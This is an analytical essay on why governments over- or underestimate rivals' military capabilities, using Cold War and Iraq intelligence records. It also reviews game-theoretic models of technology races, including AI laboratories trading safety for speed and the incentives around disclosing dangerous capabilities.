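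### Systematic studies of accuracy

The best way to judge how often states misjudge rivals is to check a whole set of forecasts, including the unremarkable ones. The CIA's 1989 review did this for forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces. In the 1970s, the intelligence agencies predicted the total numbers of missile launchers and bombers accurately, largely because the arms control talks had set a ceiling and the agencies assumed that Moscow would respect it. They were less accurate about the pace of change. In 1975 they predicted that the Soviet Union would replace over 90 per cent of its launchers and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent. Of 17 weapons that they had expected to enter service since 1970, ten were later than predicted, six were on time and one was early.

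The list of 17 weapons may exaggerate the agencies' tendency to forecast weapons too early, because it includes only weapons they had predicted and leaves out any that took them completely by surprise. Even so, ten forecasts that were too early against one that was too late is a strong pattern, and it agrees with Podvig's findings on accuracy.

Studies of nuclear proliferation have reached different conclusions. Nicholas Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. The assessments were very inaccurate in the late 1950s and very accurate in the 1960s, which he attributes to learning from early failures. Research described on Good Authority, a political science website, found that since the 1960s, underestimates of countries' progress towards nuclear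 weapons had been ten times as common as overestimates. The mistaken belief in Iraqi weapons in 2003 was a major exception.

The largest study of national security officials, Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), tests their intuition rather than their official work. Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true a little under 60 per cent of the time.

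Friedman also asked some officials how likely it was that the Islamic State group had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions of this kind the average total was 110. The officials were too ready to believe whichever possibility he asked about. This bias could inflate an estimate of a rival's strength if the question is whether the rival is building a large force, but lower it if the question is whether the rival is slowing down. It is also unclear how much of the bias remains in a finished estimate, which analysts spend months arguing over. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that found them underconfident.

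### When have estimates run high?

These records suggest that states tend to overestimate how quickly a rival will turn a technology it has, or is thought to have, into a large and modern force. The dreadnought scare, the two gaps of the 1950s, the Soviet missile defence and the modernisation forecasts of 1974–86 are all examples. In most of these cases, forecasters knew something about the rival's industry or tests but had to guess how much it would build. The records do not support a general bias towards overestimating rivals.

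States have predicted both too early and too late when a rival would first master a technology. Halperin and Stone thought that Americans were usually slow to believe in Soviet breakthroughs, such as the atomic bomb and Sputnik, and then too quick to expect mass production. Pearl Harbor fits the first half of this pattern, but the German atomic bomb and early forecasts of Soviet MIRVs do not. Halperin and Stone added that Americans were often surprised by how long the Soviet Union kept producing a weapon once it began, as with ICBMs in the later 1960s.

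American forecasters also rarely overlooked weapons aimed at their own country. By Wohlstetter's count, they overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs for 1963 by about as much as they underestimated the number of missiles aimed at Europe.

After analysts misjudge a rival in one direction, their next estimates are also more likely to err in the other. Wohlstetter thought the overestimates behind the missile gap were partly a reaction to having underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could test an ICBM, and that embarrassment over the gap then encouraged the low forecasts of the 1960s. Those forecasts later gave Team B its best argument.

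## Why do estimates of a hidden rival tend to run high?

Writers blame high estimates of a rival's forces on caution, mistaken assumptions, self-interest, enemy boasting and secrecy. All of these can operate at once, but they would produce different patterns of error, and enough Cold War estimates are now public to look for those patterns.

### Caution

Suppose planners must decide how many enemy weapons to prepare for. They believe that failing to prepare for a weapon would do nine times as much harm as preparing for one that doesn't exist. They should keep raising the number until there is only a one in ten chance that the rival has more, which puts them at the 90th percentile of the possible numbers. At that point, the expected harm from stopping (9 × 0.1) equals the expected harm from preparing for one more weapon (1 × 0.9).

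Suppose a country builds enough weapons to match the 90th percentile of its estimate of a rival's arsenal. If the rival is equally likely to have any number of weapons from 200 to 300, the 90th percentile is 290. If the rival is more secretive and the range is 0 to 500, it is 450, although the average is still 250. Secrecy can therefore raise armament even when nobody is biased or wrong about the odds.

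The result depends on how harmful planners think each error is relative to the other. If they thought the two errors equally harmful, they would prepare for 250 weapons whether the range was narrow or wide. If they thought a needless weapon three times as harmful as a missing one, perhaps because it would frighten the rival into building more, they would prepare for the 25th percentile, which is 225 weapons with the narrow range and 125 with the wide one. Secrecy would then lead them to arm less. American analysts of the 1950s rarely considered how the Soviets would react, so they assumed that an overestimate did little harm.

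According to Garthoff, nobody ever asked directly whether American policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but analysts sometimes made it for them by leaning towards the worst case they found plausible. Planners can then add a second allowance for caution. In the example with the wide range, an analyst might report 450 weapons instead of 250. Planners who took 450 for the middle of an equally wide range would add another 200 and prepare for 650, although the rival cannot have more than 500.

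Caution could explain why estimates of Soviet ICBMs fell in 1961, since satellites had narrowed the range of possible numbers and left analysts less uncertainty to allow for. It does not explain the following years well. In 1964 the agencies forecast 400–700 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1970, and there were 1,371. Being caught unprepared was no less dangerous than before, so analysts still had reason to be cautious. But allowing for uncertainty helps only if the analysts' range includes the true number, and theirs was too narrow because they were too confident that they knew what Soviet leaders wanted.

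### What the rival could build, and what it wanted

Analysts who do not know how many missiles a factory makes may use the number it could make. Output cannot exceed capacity, so this pushes estimates up unless the analysts also underestimate the factory's capacity. American agencies estimated Soviet missile numbers this way until Defense Secretary Gates announced the change to probable figures in 1960, and to some extent afterwards. The CIA's 1968 review adds that the estimators expected a smooth buildup. The United States had too little experience with its own missiles to judge how much trouble the Soviet Union would have producing and deploying its cumbersome missile.

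American analysts made a similar error about the Soviet army. They were probably right that it had about 175 divisions, the number that had alarmed NATO in 1952, but most of the divisions were short of men. The analysts had assumed that divisions averaged 70 per cent of full strength, and Garthoff writes that later work put the average at about half that. The divisions in East Germany, which Western observers could watch closely, were unusually well manned.

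To forecast a rival's forces from its capacity to build them, analysts must also assume that it wants to use that capacity. Analysts who lack evidence of a rival's aims often assume that it wants what their own country would want, a habit called mirror-imaging. For example, the US Air Force used tanker aircraft to extend the range of its bombers, and in 1954 American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 850 tankers by 1959. The Soviet air force had no experience of refuelling in flight at the time, and it never acquired more than about 70 tankers.

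The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) gives some reasons why Soviet priorities differed. Russia had no comparable tradition of long-range aviation, and until 1960 its missiles belonged to the Ground Forces, which had no interest in striking another continent. American and NATO nuclear forces were also close to the Soviet border, so Moscow gave high priority to weapons that could hit them.

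American agencies called Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles "peripheral" and kept expecting the Soviet Union to stop building them. In February 1960 they forecast 250 launchers. They had to raise the forecast four times before getting it right, and the total reached 709. As late as 1963 they admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging.

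Mirror-imaging also led some analysts to credit Soviet weapons with abilities they lacked. The Soviet Union spent heavily on air defences that could do little against the Strategic Air Command. This puzzled American estimators, who thought mainly about the Strategic Air Command, while Soviet planners also had to consider the other air forces around their borders. Some officials in the US Air Force and the Defense Department wrongly concluded that one of the systems, the SA-5, must be able to shoot down missiles.

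Team B, the outside panel that attacked the agencies' work in 1976, blamed mirror-imaging for the opposite error, underestimating the Soviet Union. In the text reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), the panel complained that the agencies treated deterrence as an alternative to being able to fight a nuclear war, and so overlooked the possibility that Soviet leaders wanted both. The panel also rejected the agencies' belief that Moscow wanted to move the competition out of the military field and spend the money elsewhere.

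The low ICBM forecasts of the 1960s support part of this complaint. The agencies assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred protected missiles could provide. Garthoff points out that the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet it had already decided on more than 1,000. The agencies had expected the Soviet Union to follow American theory, ignoring that the United States itself had not. Mirror-imaging explains which weapons they misjudged, but it could make an estimate too low as easily as too high.

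### What British analysts made of the same evidence

British and American analysts had very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence on Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961, but the British estimates of ICBMs were more accurate, largely because they rested on different assumptions. *Living in the Shadow*, a University of Westminster thesis on British intelligence and Soviet nuclear weapons, finds that the British generally allowed more time between a missile's tests and its deployment. In early 1959 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected a Soviet missile with a range of 3,500 nautical miles to be available in 1961–63. After Sputnik, American agencies had expected the first ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest.

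The British estimates were better only by comparison, and they were still too high. Later in 1959 the committee thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of ICBMs by 1962, but it actually had 38 launchers that year. In 1958 the committee had forecast 370 heavy bombers by 1962, nearly twice as many as the Soviet Union ever had, even counting tankers.

British analysts may also have found it easier to be calm about ICBMs because they did not expect the Soviet Union to use them against Britain. Their estimates of the shorter-range missiles that could reach Britain were relatively poor for most of the period.

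In 1959 a group under Sir Richard Powell, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, studied whether Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile meant for underground silos, could survive a surprise attack by shorter-range Soviet missiles. The group was told to make worst-case assumptions. It assumed that the Soviet missiles had three-megaton warheads and Western accuracy, and concluded that 300–400 of them would destroy 95 per cent of the British force.

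The group's worst case overestimated the quality of Soviet missiles but underestimated their number. The real warheads were probably about one megaton, and the main missile, the SS-4, was only about half as accurate as the group assumed. However, the Soviet Union had 608 SS-4s by 1965, many more than the group expected. Britain cancelled its Blue Streak weapons programme in April 1960, partly because of this alarming estimate and partly because of the programme's cost.

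### Interested sources

The argument over Blue Streak also shows that an armed service does not always want a high estimate. The Air Ministry, which wanted the missile, appeared to believe that the Soviet Union would not build a force large enough to destroy it. The Royal Navy hoped to take over the nuclear role with Polaris submarines, so it had a strong motive to think Blue Streak vulnerable.

The US Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles, made the highest American forecasts of the Soviet missile force. In June 1961 it thought the Soviet Union might have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers in 1963–65 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971. The State Department had no missiles to buy, but Garthoff notes that its intelligence office made estimates nearly as high as the Air Force's during the missile gap.

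The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 give a rough idea of how much self-interest affected the estimates. The Air Force forecast 50 more launchers than the CIA, and the Army and Navy, its rivals for money, forecast 100 fewer than the CIA. Self-interest might explain those differences if the CIA had no stake in the answer. It cannot explain why the CIA's own forecast was 146 launchers too high, or why the Army and Navy, which would have gained from a low figure, still forecast more than ten times the true number. By 1964 even the Air Force was forecasting too few launchers. It predicted 600–900 for mid-1970, and even the top of that range was a third below the true number.

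A dispute over Soviet manpower shows how hard it is to tell whether self-interest or inattention made an estimate too high. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that his armed forces had 3,624,000 men, while the American estimate was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles ordered a new study, and each American service supplied a figure for its Soviet counterpart. These figures added up to more than the old estimate. When the CIA asked the services to justify them in detail, they often could not, and the new estimate described Khrushchev's number as "substantially correct".

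The services had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but Garthoff attributes part of the error to their focus on equipment. The Air Force had been counting aircraft and the Navy ships, and neither had paid much attention to troop numbers. Earlier in the decade, American estimates had also missed an increase in Soviet forces to nearly six million men.

Contractors have a stake in the estimates too. Thielmann's article for the Arms Control Association points out that the government often asks for assessments of foreign missile defences from firms that could win contracts to overcome them. Yet Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the Atlas missile, was the one who noticed that the Soviet Union had run too few tests for the forecasts to be right.

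Pressure from political officials is better documented. In June 1969, estimators wrote in a draft that a version of the Soviet SS-9 missile did not carry multiple independently targeted warheads, contradicting a recent public statement by Defense Secretary Melvin Laird. National security adviser Henry Kissinger intervened with the CIA's director. The estimators changed the wording but kept the finding, and within about a year everyone accepted it.

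A few months later, Laird's office objected to another passage, which said that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to develop the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The director deleted the passage, and the State Department put it back as a dissent.

Officials can also choose which estimates to talk about. Under Presidents Carter and Reagan, they often cited an estimate that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4–5 per cent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged about 2 per cent, with almost none in weapons procurement. Congress heard the new figures in 1983, and Garthoff writes that administration spokesmen then stopped referring to the matter. The original estimate may have been an honest mistake, but it suited the administration not to discuss the correction.

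Politicians of either party, in or out of office, can be tempted to overstate a threat. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes a long tradition of overstatement when leaders prepare the public for sacrifice. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) finds that both American parties have long used appeals to fear, with China as one example. When an estimate gives a range, a politician can overstate the threat without inventing anything by quoting only the top of the range.

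The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* explains why few people organize against exaggerated threat claims. The benefits of an ambitious foreign policy go to a few interests, while the costs spread across the population. The extra $900 million that Congress gave the Air Force in 1956 came to a little over $5 for each American. Hardly anyone would campaign over $5, but the total mattered a great deal to the companies that built bombers. This better explains why exaggerated claims survive than why analysts believe them in the first place.

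### Boasts and secret refutations

A weak state can gain by seeming strong, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about missiles. Such boasts work only when outsiders cannot check them, and Parkinson and Potter note that Soviet security hid almost all of the industrial effort behind the missile programme.

Analysts could still discount Khrushchev's claims. According to *Living in the Shadow*, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee concluded in January 1960 that he "frequently exaggerates" his progress with missiles. The head of another British intelligence body told the defence minister that one such exaggeration was the claim that a single factory was making 250 long-range rockets a year. Only months earlier, the CIA had accepted Khrushchev's announcement of mass production.

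Deception pushes estimates up only when the rival wants to look strong. Some rivals hide their strength instead, as Japan did with its shallow-water torpedoes before Pearl Harbor. Khrushchev told the truth about the size of the Soviet army when he wanted credit for cutting it by a third.

Secrecy at home is more one-sided, because it tends to hide the reassuring evidence. A rival's most alarming achievements are often public, like Sputnik or a formation of bombers over Moscow. Evidence that it has few weapons tends to consist of empty airfields and an absence of launch sites. A government finds this evidence by secret means, and revealing them may help the rival hide better. In 1956 the rules protecting the U-2 kept its photographs from Congress and even from many analysts who worked on the estimates.

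Secrecy mattered less during the missile gap than it might seem. According to the CIA's 1968 review, the agencies shared all their evidence with one another, and until 1961 they had no conclusive proof against the gap to hide. The estimates were secret, but the administration's defenders and critics both used the general conclusions in public. If Eisenhower had published the February 1960 estimate in full, readers would have learned how thin the evidence was, but they would also have seen a forecast that implied a Soviet lead.

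### Honest uncertainty or manipulation?

Thrall and Cramer group theories of threat inflation by the cause each proposes. Realists argue that leaders cannot know a rival's intentions and therefore prepare for the worst. Psychological theories attribute inflation to errors in how people process information, such as excusing their own side's arms purchases but not a rival's. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, attribute it to a nation's identity and values. Theories of domestic politics emphasize the bureaucracies, politicians and interest groups that benefit from fear.

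Kaufmann's account of the Iraq war is mainly about domestic politics. Before 2002 most American experts agreed that the United States could contain Iraq within its region. The Bush administration raised a different question, whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans directly, rather than argue against regional containment. This question divided the people who had supported containment.

The administration also had the authority of the presidency and controlled secret intelligence. Opposition politicians feared looking weak, and the press relied heavily on officials. In two weeks of television news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 sources quoted were American officials, and only 4 per cent were Americans expressing doubts.

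The political scientist Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). Thrall and Cramer cite him for the realist objection that people can rarely tell at the time which estimates are implausible.

Secret papers can often show later whether leaders were honestly uncertain or exaggerating. If they were uncertain, their private estimates should be about as alarming as their public claims. The two broadly matched during the missile gap, but not in 2002. Kaufmann points out that the Bush administration published part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but kept forty caveats and dissents secret until July 2003. In one of them, the State Department refused to accept that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

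The errors in the 1950s estimates also look honest by Kaufmann's test, because the claims on unrelated questions did not all point to the worst case. The agencies overestimated Soviet heavy bombers, submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters, but they underestimated Soviet military spending, uranium production, medium bombers and, for a time, soldiers.

Team B's record is more one-sided. Garthoff finds that it wrongly corrected the agencies on several important points, each time making the Soviet Union look more dangerous. The panel even treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as ominous. Garthoff had worked on official estimates and severely criticized the panel, but he is right about its figures for bombers and missile accuracy. The pattern does not prove dishonesty, because the panel's sponsors had wanted members with a darker view of Soviet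 aims.

People who are honestly uncertain should also change their minds when better evidence arrives. In 1961, the CIA revised its view of the missile gap within months, but Air Force intelligence did so only partly. In early 2003, international inspectors reported that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme. Vice President Cheney answered that the head of their agency was wrong, and the administration went to war the same month. Kaufmann's explanation fits the Iraq evidence better than honest uncertainty does, at least for how officials presented the threat, but uncertainty explains more of the missile gap.

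American politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union seems to have exaggerated too, even though its leaders faced no competitive elections and their main rival published its defence budgets. Garthoff cautions that the evidence is incomplete, but it suggests that Soviet intelligence considerably overstated the West's strength and readiness for war. In 1981 it began an unparalleled alert, lasting much of the decade, for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO.

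## When does uncertainty about a rival make a technology race more dangerous?

In a race to be first with a new technology, a state can't treat its rival's capability as fixed, as a planner arming against a hidden arsenal can, because the rival is also deciding how fast to go. Both sides may skip safety work to save time. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models such a race to find out whether states are safer knowing more about each other or less. The answer depends on how close the two states are in the race and how much a small lead matters.

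### Trading safety for performance

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state's capability, x, represents its resources and skill. It is fixed during the race and equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each state then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows the state down, so its performance is k = x − s. If it wins the race, the technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The disaster harms both states equally, which fits an escaped pathogen better than a rocket exploding on its own launch pad.

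The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck also matters. State 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If a state leads by 0.1 in performance, its chance of winning is 52 per cent when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one.

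A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if the rival wins and the technology works. The symbol η stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1. With η at 0.9, a safe victory for the rival is worth only 0.1, so losing is almost as bad as a disaster. If P₁ and P₂ are the two states' chances of winning, state 1 expects

s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂

Cutting safety raises its chance of winning but makes a win worth less.

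### What the states know

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, so both choose the same safety level. In the second, each knows only its own. A weak state cuts safety because it is probably behind, while a strong one can be more careful. In the third, each knows both capabilities and chooses its safety level based on the gap between them.

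The third case is easiest to follow when the better performer always wins. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the laggard must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s to the laggard. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if (1 − η)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/η. The leader chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/η, which is the highest safety level that meets this condition.

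With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses full safety, and there is no disaster. A leader that is only 0.09 ahead chooses safety of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. When two states learn each other's capability, the risk therefore falls if the gap turns out to be large and rises if it turns out to be small.

Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. The main example in the paper sets μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9. Solving the model's equations for that example gives roughly these risks of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the states might have:

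| Decisiveness, m | States know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Full knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues place the change at the same point. The main reason is that safety depends strongly on decisiveness in close races. When two states know they are exactly equal, each chooses safety of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. That is 0.11 when m is 20, 0.37 when m is 6, and 1 once m falls to about 2.2, because cutting corners then adds too little to a state's chance of winning. When each state knows only its own capability, the typical winner is some way ahead in performance. A moderate fall in m hardly changes its chance of winning, so it has less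 reason to change its behaviour.

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, because a state that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. It is also the least realistic case, because governments know something about their own laboratories.

The bottom row is the earlier model of teams racing to develop artificial intelligence (AI) from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). At this limit, private and full knowledge are almost equally dangerous in the example. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition for full knowledge to be more dangerous at the limit. When η is 0.9, it requires μ above 2.84, which their example does not meet. This condition is stricter than necessary, because by the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, full knowledge becomes more dangerous once μ exceeds almost exactly 1.44.

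Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams would be better off not knowing each other's capabilities, or even their own. Their formulas support this only in part. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each of two teams knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when each knows both. In the example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 20 to 68 per cent when teams know no capabilities, and from about 49 to 74 per cent whether they know only their own or everyone's.

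### A leader that misjudges its lead

Each state in these models is uncertain about its rival's capabilities, but it knows the true range of possibilities and how likely each one is. Its estimate of a particular rival may be wrong, but it cannot consistently overestimate its rivals. The models therefore do not cover inflated beliefs like those behind the bomber and missile gaps.

The limiting case can be extended to cover mistaken estimates of the gap, although Emery-Xu and colleagues do not do this. Suppose the leader is 0.9 ahead but believes it is only 0.09 ahead. It chooses safety of 0.1 instead of 1 and faces a 90 per cent chance of disaster instead of none, although it would have won either way. With m at 6, the same mistake raises the risk from about 17 per cent to about 60 per cent, assuming that the laggard knows the true gap and does not notice the leader's mistake.

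During the missile gap, the stronger state believed it was behind. In the limiting case, a laggard chooses 1 − η times the leader's safety level, so a state that believes it is 0.9 behind chooses 0.1. The low safety level does no harm if the state really is behind, because it loses the race. If it is ahead, it wins with a technology that has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Underestimating a rival can be just as dangerous. A leader that is 0.09 ahead but believes it is 0.9 ahead will choose full safety. If the laggard knows the true gap and assumes the leader does too, it will choose safety of 0.01 and win unexpectedly, making disaster almost certain. If the laggard realises that the leader is complacent, it can win with safety of just under 0.91. The danger therefore depends on both the leader's mistake and whether the laggard knows about it.

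Real governments may also misjudge the odds. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that leaders and advisers often overstate how precise their information is, and that certainty about an opponent's military strength reduces the risk of war only when the evidence justifies it. He finds this overconfidence most common when the people who run a country's diplomacy don't help make the estimates.

### Missiles, Sputnik and the atomic bomb

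Emery-Xu and colleagues use the ICBM race as their example of a large gap with private information. In their account, Khrushchev hoped his boasts would persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete, but he offered no proof. The United States believed it was behind and raced, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing its capabilities.

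The case does not fit the model well. The United States was the stronger state, and in the model a strong state that knows only its own capability correctly concludes that it is probably ahead and chooses high safety. American officials concluded the opposite, which is the kind of error the model rules out. The 1,000 missiles also came from a race for numbers. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the American strategy risky but do not name a safety test that anyone skipped.

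McNamara proposed his 1,000 Minutemen just as the missile gap officially ended, which also suggests that disclosure would not have stopped the buildup. Disclosure might have had more effect before the years of public alarm.

Sputnik is their example of a close race with public information, and it fits better. Before its launch, American officials underestimated Soviet progress, and Eisenhower gave the American satellite project, Vanguard, a low priority. Sputnik changed that within weeks. An American launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded in January 1958.

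The launch of Sputnik clearly sped up the American programme, but it is harder to see how it created the kind of danger the model describes. A failed satellite launch does not harm the rival, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. The United States had also already lost the race to launch the first satellite, so its response shows how a loser behaves in the next race, while the basic model includes only one race.

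The paper completes its comparison with two nuclear examples. States that accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind and mostly do not race. South Africa built its bombs in secret, which according to the paper avoided provoking rivals. The paper classifies South Africa as close to a capable leader, although the country was far behind both superpowers. The four cases illustrate the four combinations of gap and information, but they are too few and too loosely matched to test the model.

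Their evidence on decisiveness comes from the first atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose sharply, and in July 1945 the American project carried out the first nuclear test, Trinity. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the test.

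The early part of this history supports the model, since scientists became more secretive and the government more committed as success looked more certain. The Trinity test does not support it, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The race with Germany that started the project therefore cannot explain why the United States accepted the remaining risk.

### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race over many rounds. Each state starts with limited technical knowledge, may learn more in every round, and can see how much the other knows. A state can deploy the technology now or wait until it understands it better. If it deploys, it can choose a more powerful version, which improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster.

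When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits to deploy its technology. The race then becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up, as in the close races that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. When enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology might still work, the laggard takes the risk of deploying early, and catching up makes the race safer.

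A mild version of this also occurs in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. When m is 2, evenly matched states choose full safety, but a state that is 0.9 behind cuts its safety to about 0.74, which raises the overall risk from zero to about 6 per cent.

A state that wrongly believes it is behind can act as recklessly as one that is. American officials who believed in the missile gap thought they were trailing a hostile rival but could still catch up. Stafford and colleagues expect the most reckless behaviour from states in that position. If both states wrongly believed they were behind, neither would act with the caution expected of a leader.

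Stafford and colleagues also show how making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example with low enmity and one state ahead, they vary the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys the most powerful version it can build. Below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy that version. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits, and above that the leader waits too. An improvement that cuts the risk from 18 to 16 per cent could therefore lead the laggard to deploy and leave both states worse off. A laggard that wrongly believed the technology had become safer would have the same incentive to deploy, even though the risk had not fallen.

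### Why states hide or exaggerate their strength

Governments have some choice about what their rivals know, but Emery-Xu and colleagues take each state's knowledge as given. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to prove their strength without giving up much, so secrecy is often deliberate.

One motive for secrecy is to bargain for better terms. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, who argue that states keep their capabilities private for this reason even when it increases the risk of war. A state with few weapons can hold out for more if its rival thinks it might have many.

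*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains how this kind of doubt could reduce arming. In its model, a small power decides whether to try to acquire advanced weapons and whether to admit inspectors. A big power then decides whether to attack. The small power does not know whether the big power is a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that would attack an unarmed country but might leave an armed one alone.

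If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is exposed to opportunists and has a strong reason to arm. If it keeps its capabilities secret, doubt gives it some protection, and it may decide that the weapons are not worth the cost. Under some conditions, both countries are better off without inspections. But when secrecy does little to discourage arming, opportunists are better off with inspections, because they want to know whether an attack would be safe.

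The drawback of ambiguity is that the big power sometimes attacks by mistake. Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States invaded partly because it believed he had such weapons. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) studies a similar dilemma, in which a country faces one adversary that would attack if it were weak and another that would attack if it were becoming strong. Ambiguity can be the best policy for such a country, depending on how aggressive its adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

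Khrushchev went beyond ambiguity and claimed missiles he did not have. In the limiting case of the race model, such a boast can help a weak state if its rival believes the gap is too wide to close and gives up. But a rival that believes it is only slightly behind competes harder. American officials of the late 1950s expected the Soviet lead to be temporary, so they had good reason to compete.

Fear of a rival's aims can also start a race when everyone knows the size of both arsenals. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who would almost certainly both prefer that neither acquired new weapons, but each would arm if it expected the other to. Even a small chance that one of them wants the weapons whatever the other does can make an arms race certain, because each player arms partly out of fear that the other is afraid. If that chance is small enough, talks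 can make a race very unlikely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies related reasoning to powerful AI, where a state may not know whether a rival with a decisive advantage would use it to violate the state's sovereignty.

### Disclosure in a longer race

Disclosure can speed up a rival even when it is meant to make everyone safer. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models an AI laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others prepare defences, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most if the competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The competitor knows this and infers less about the laboratory's progress from each warning.

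Suppose 60 per cent of the laboratories with such proof are advanced, and the competitor gains from speeding up only if the laboratory behind a warning is at least 50 per cent likely to be advanced. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. When a warning is worth 2 to the laboratory before costs, Ding's formula implies that the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises that value to 3, laboratories issue 50 per cent more warnings, and the competitor speeds up after three-quarters of them. Advanced laboratories still issue half of the warnings, so an observer who looked only at the content of the warnings would not notice that the race had intensified.

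Ding still finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward for publishing them is better protection against one. Such a laboratory publishes a warning only when the protection outweighs the added danger from the competitor. A subsidy can lead it to publish warnings that do more harm than good.

A competitor may also doubt a warning that the technology is dangerous. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two laboratories that can share private evidence of danger. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating the risk to slow its rival down, so even strong evidence can fail to produce cooperation. This would be a suspicion of threat inflation, though the supposed threat is the technology rather than a rival.

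*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more favourable to openness. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop a technology, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The risk of a disaster that would ruin both firms rises as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is high enough, both firms can find it profitable to slow down, provided each can respond when the other speeds up. If firms can hide progress until they deploy it, one can speed up and build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer this delay, the harder it is to sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

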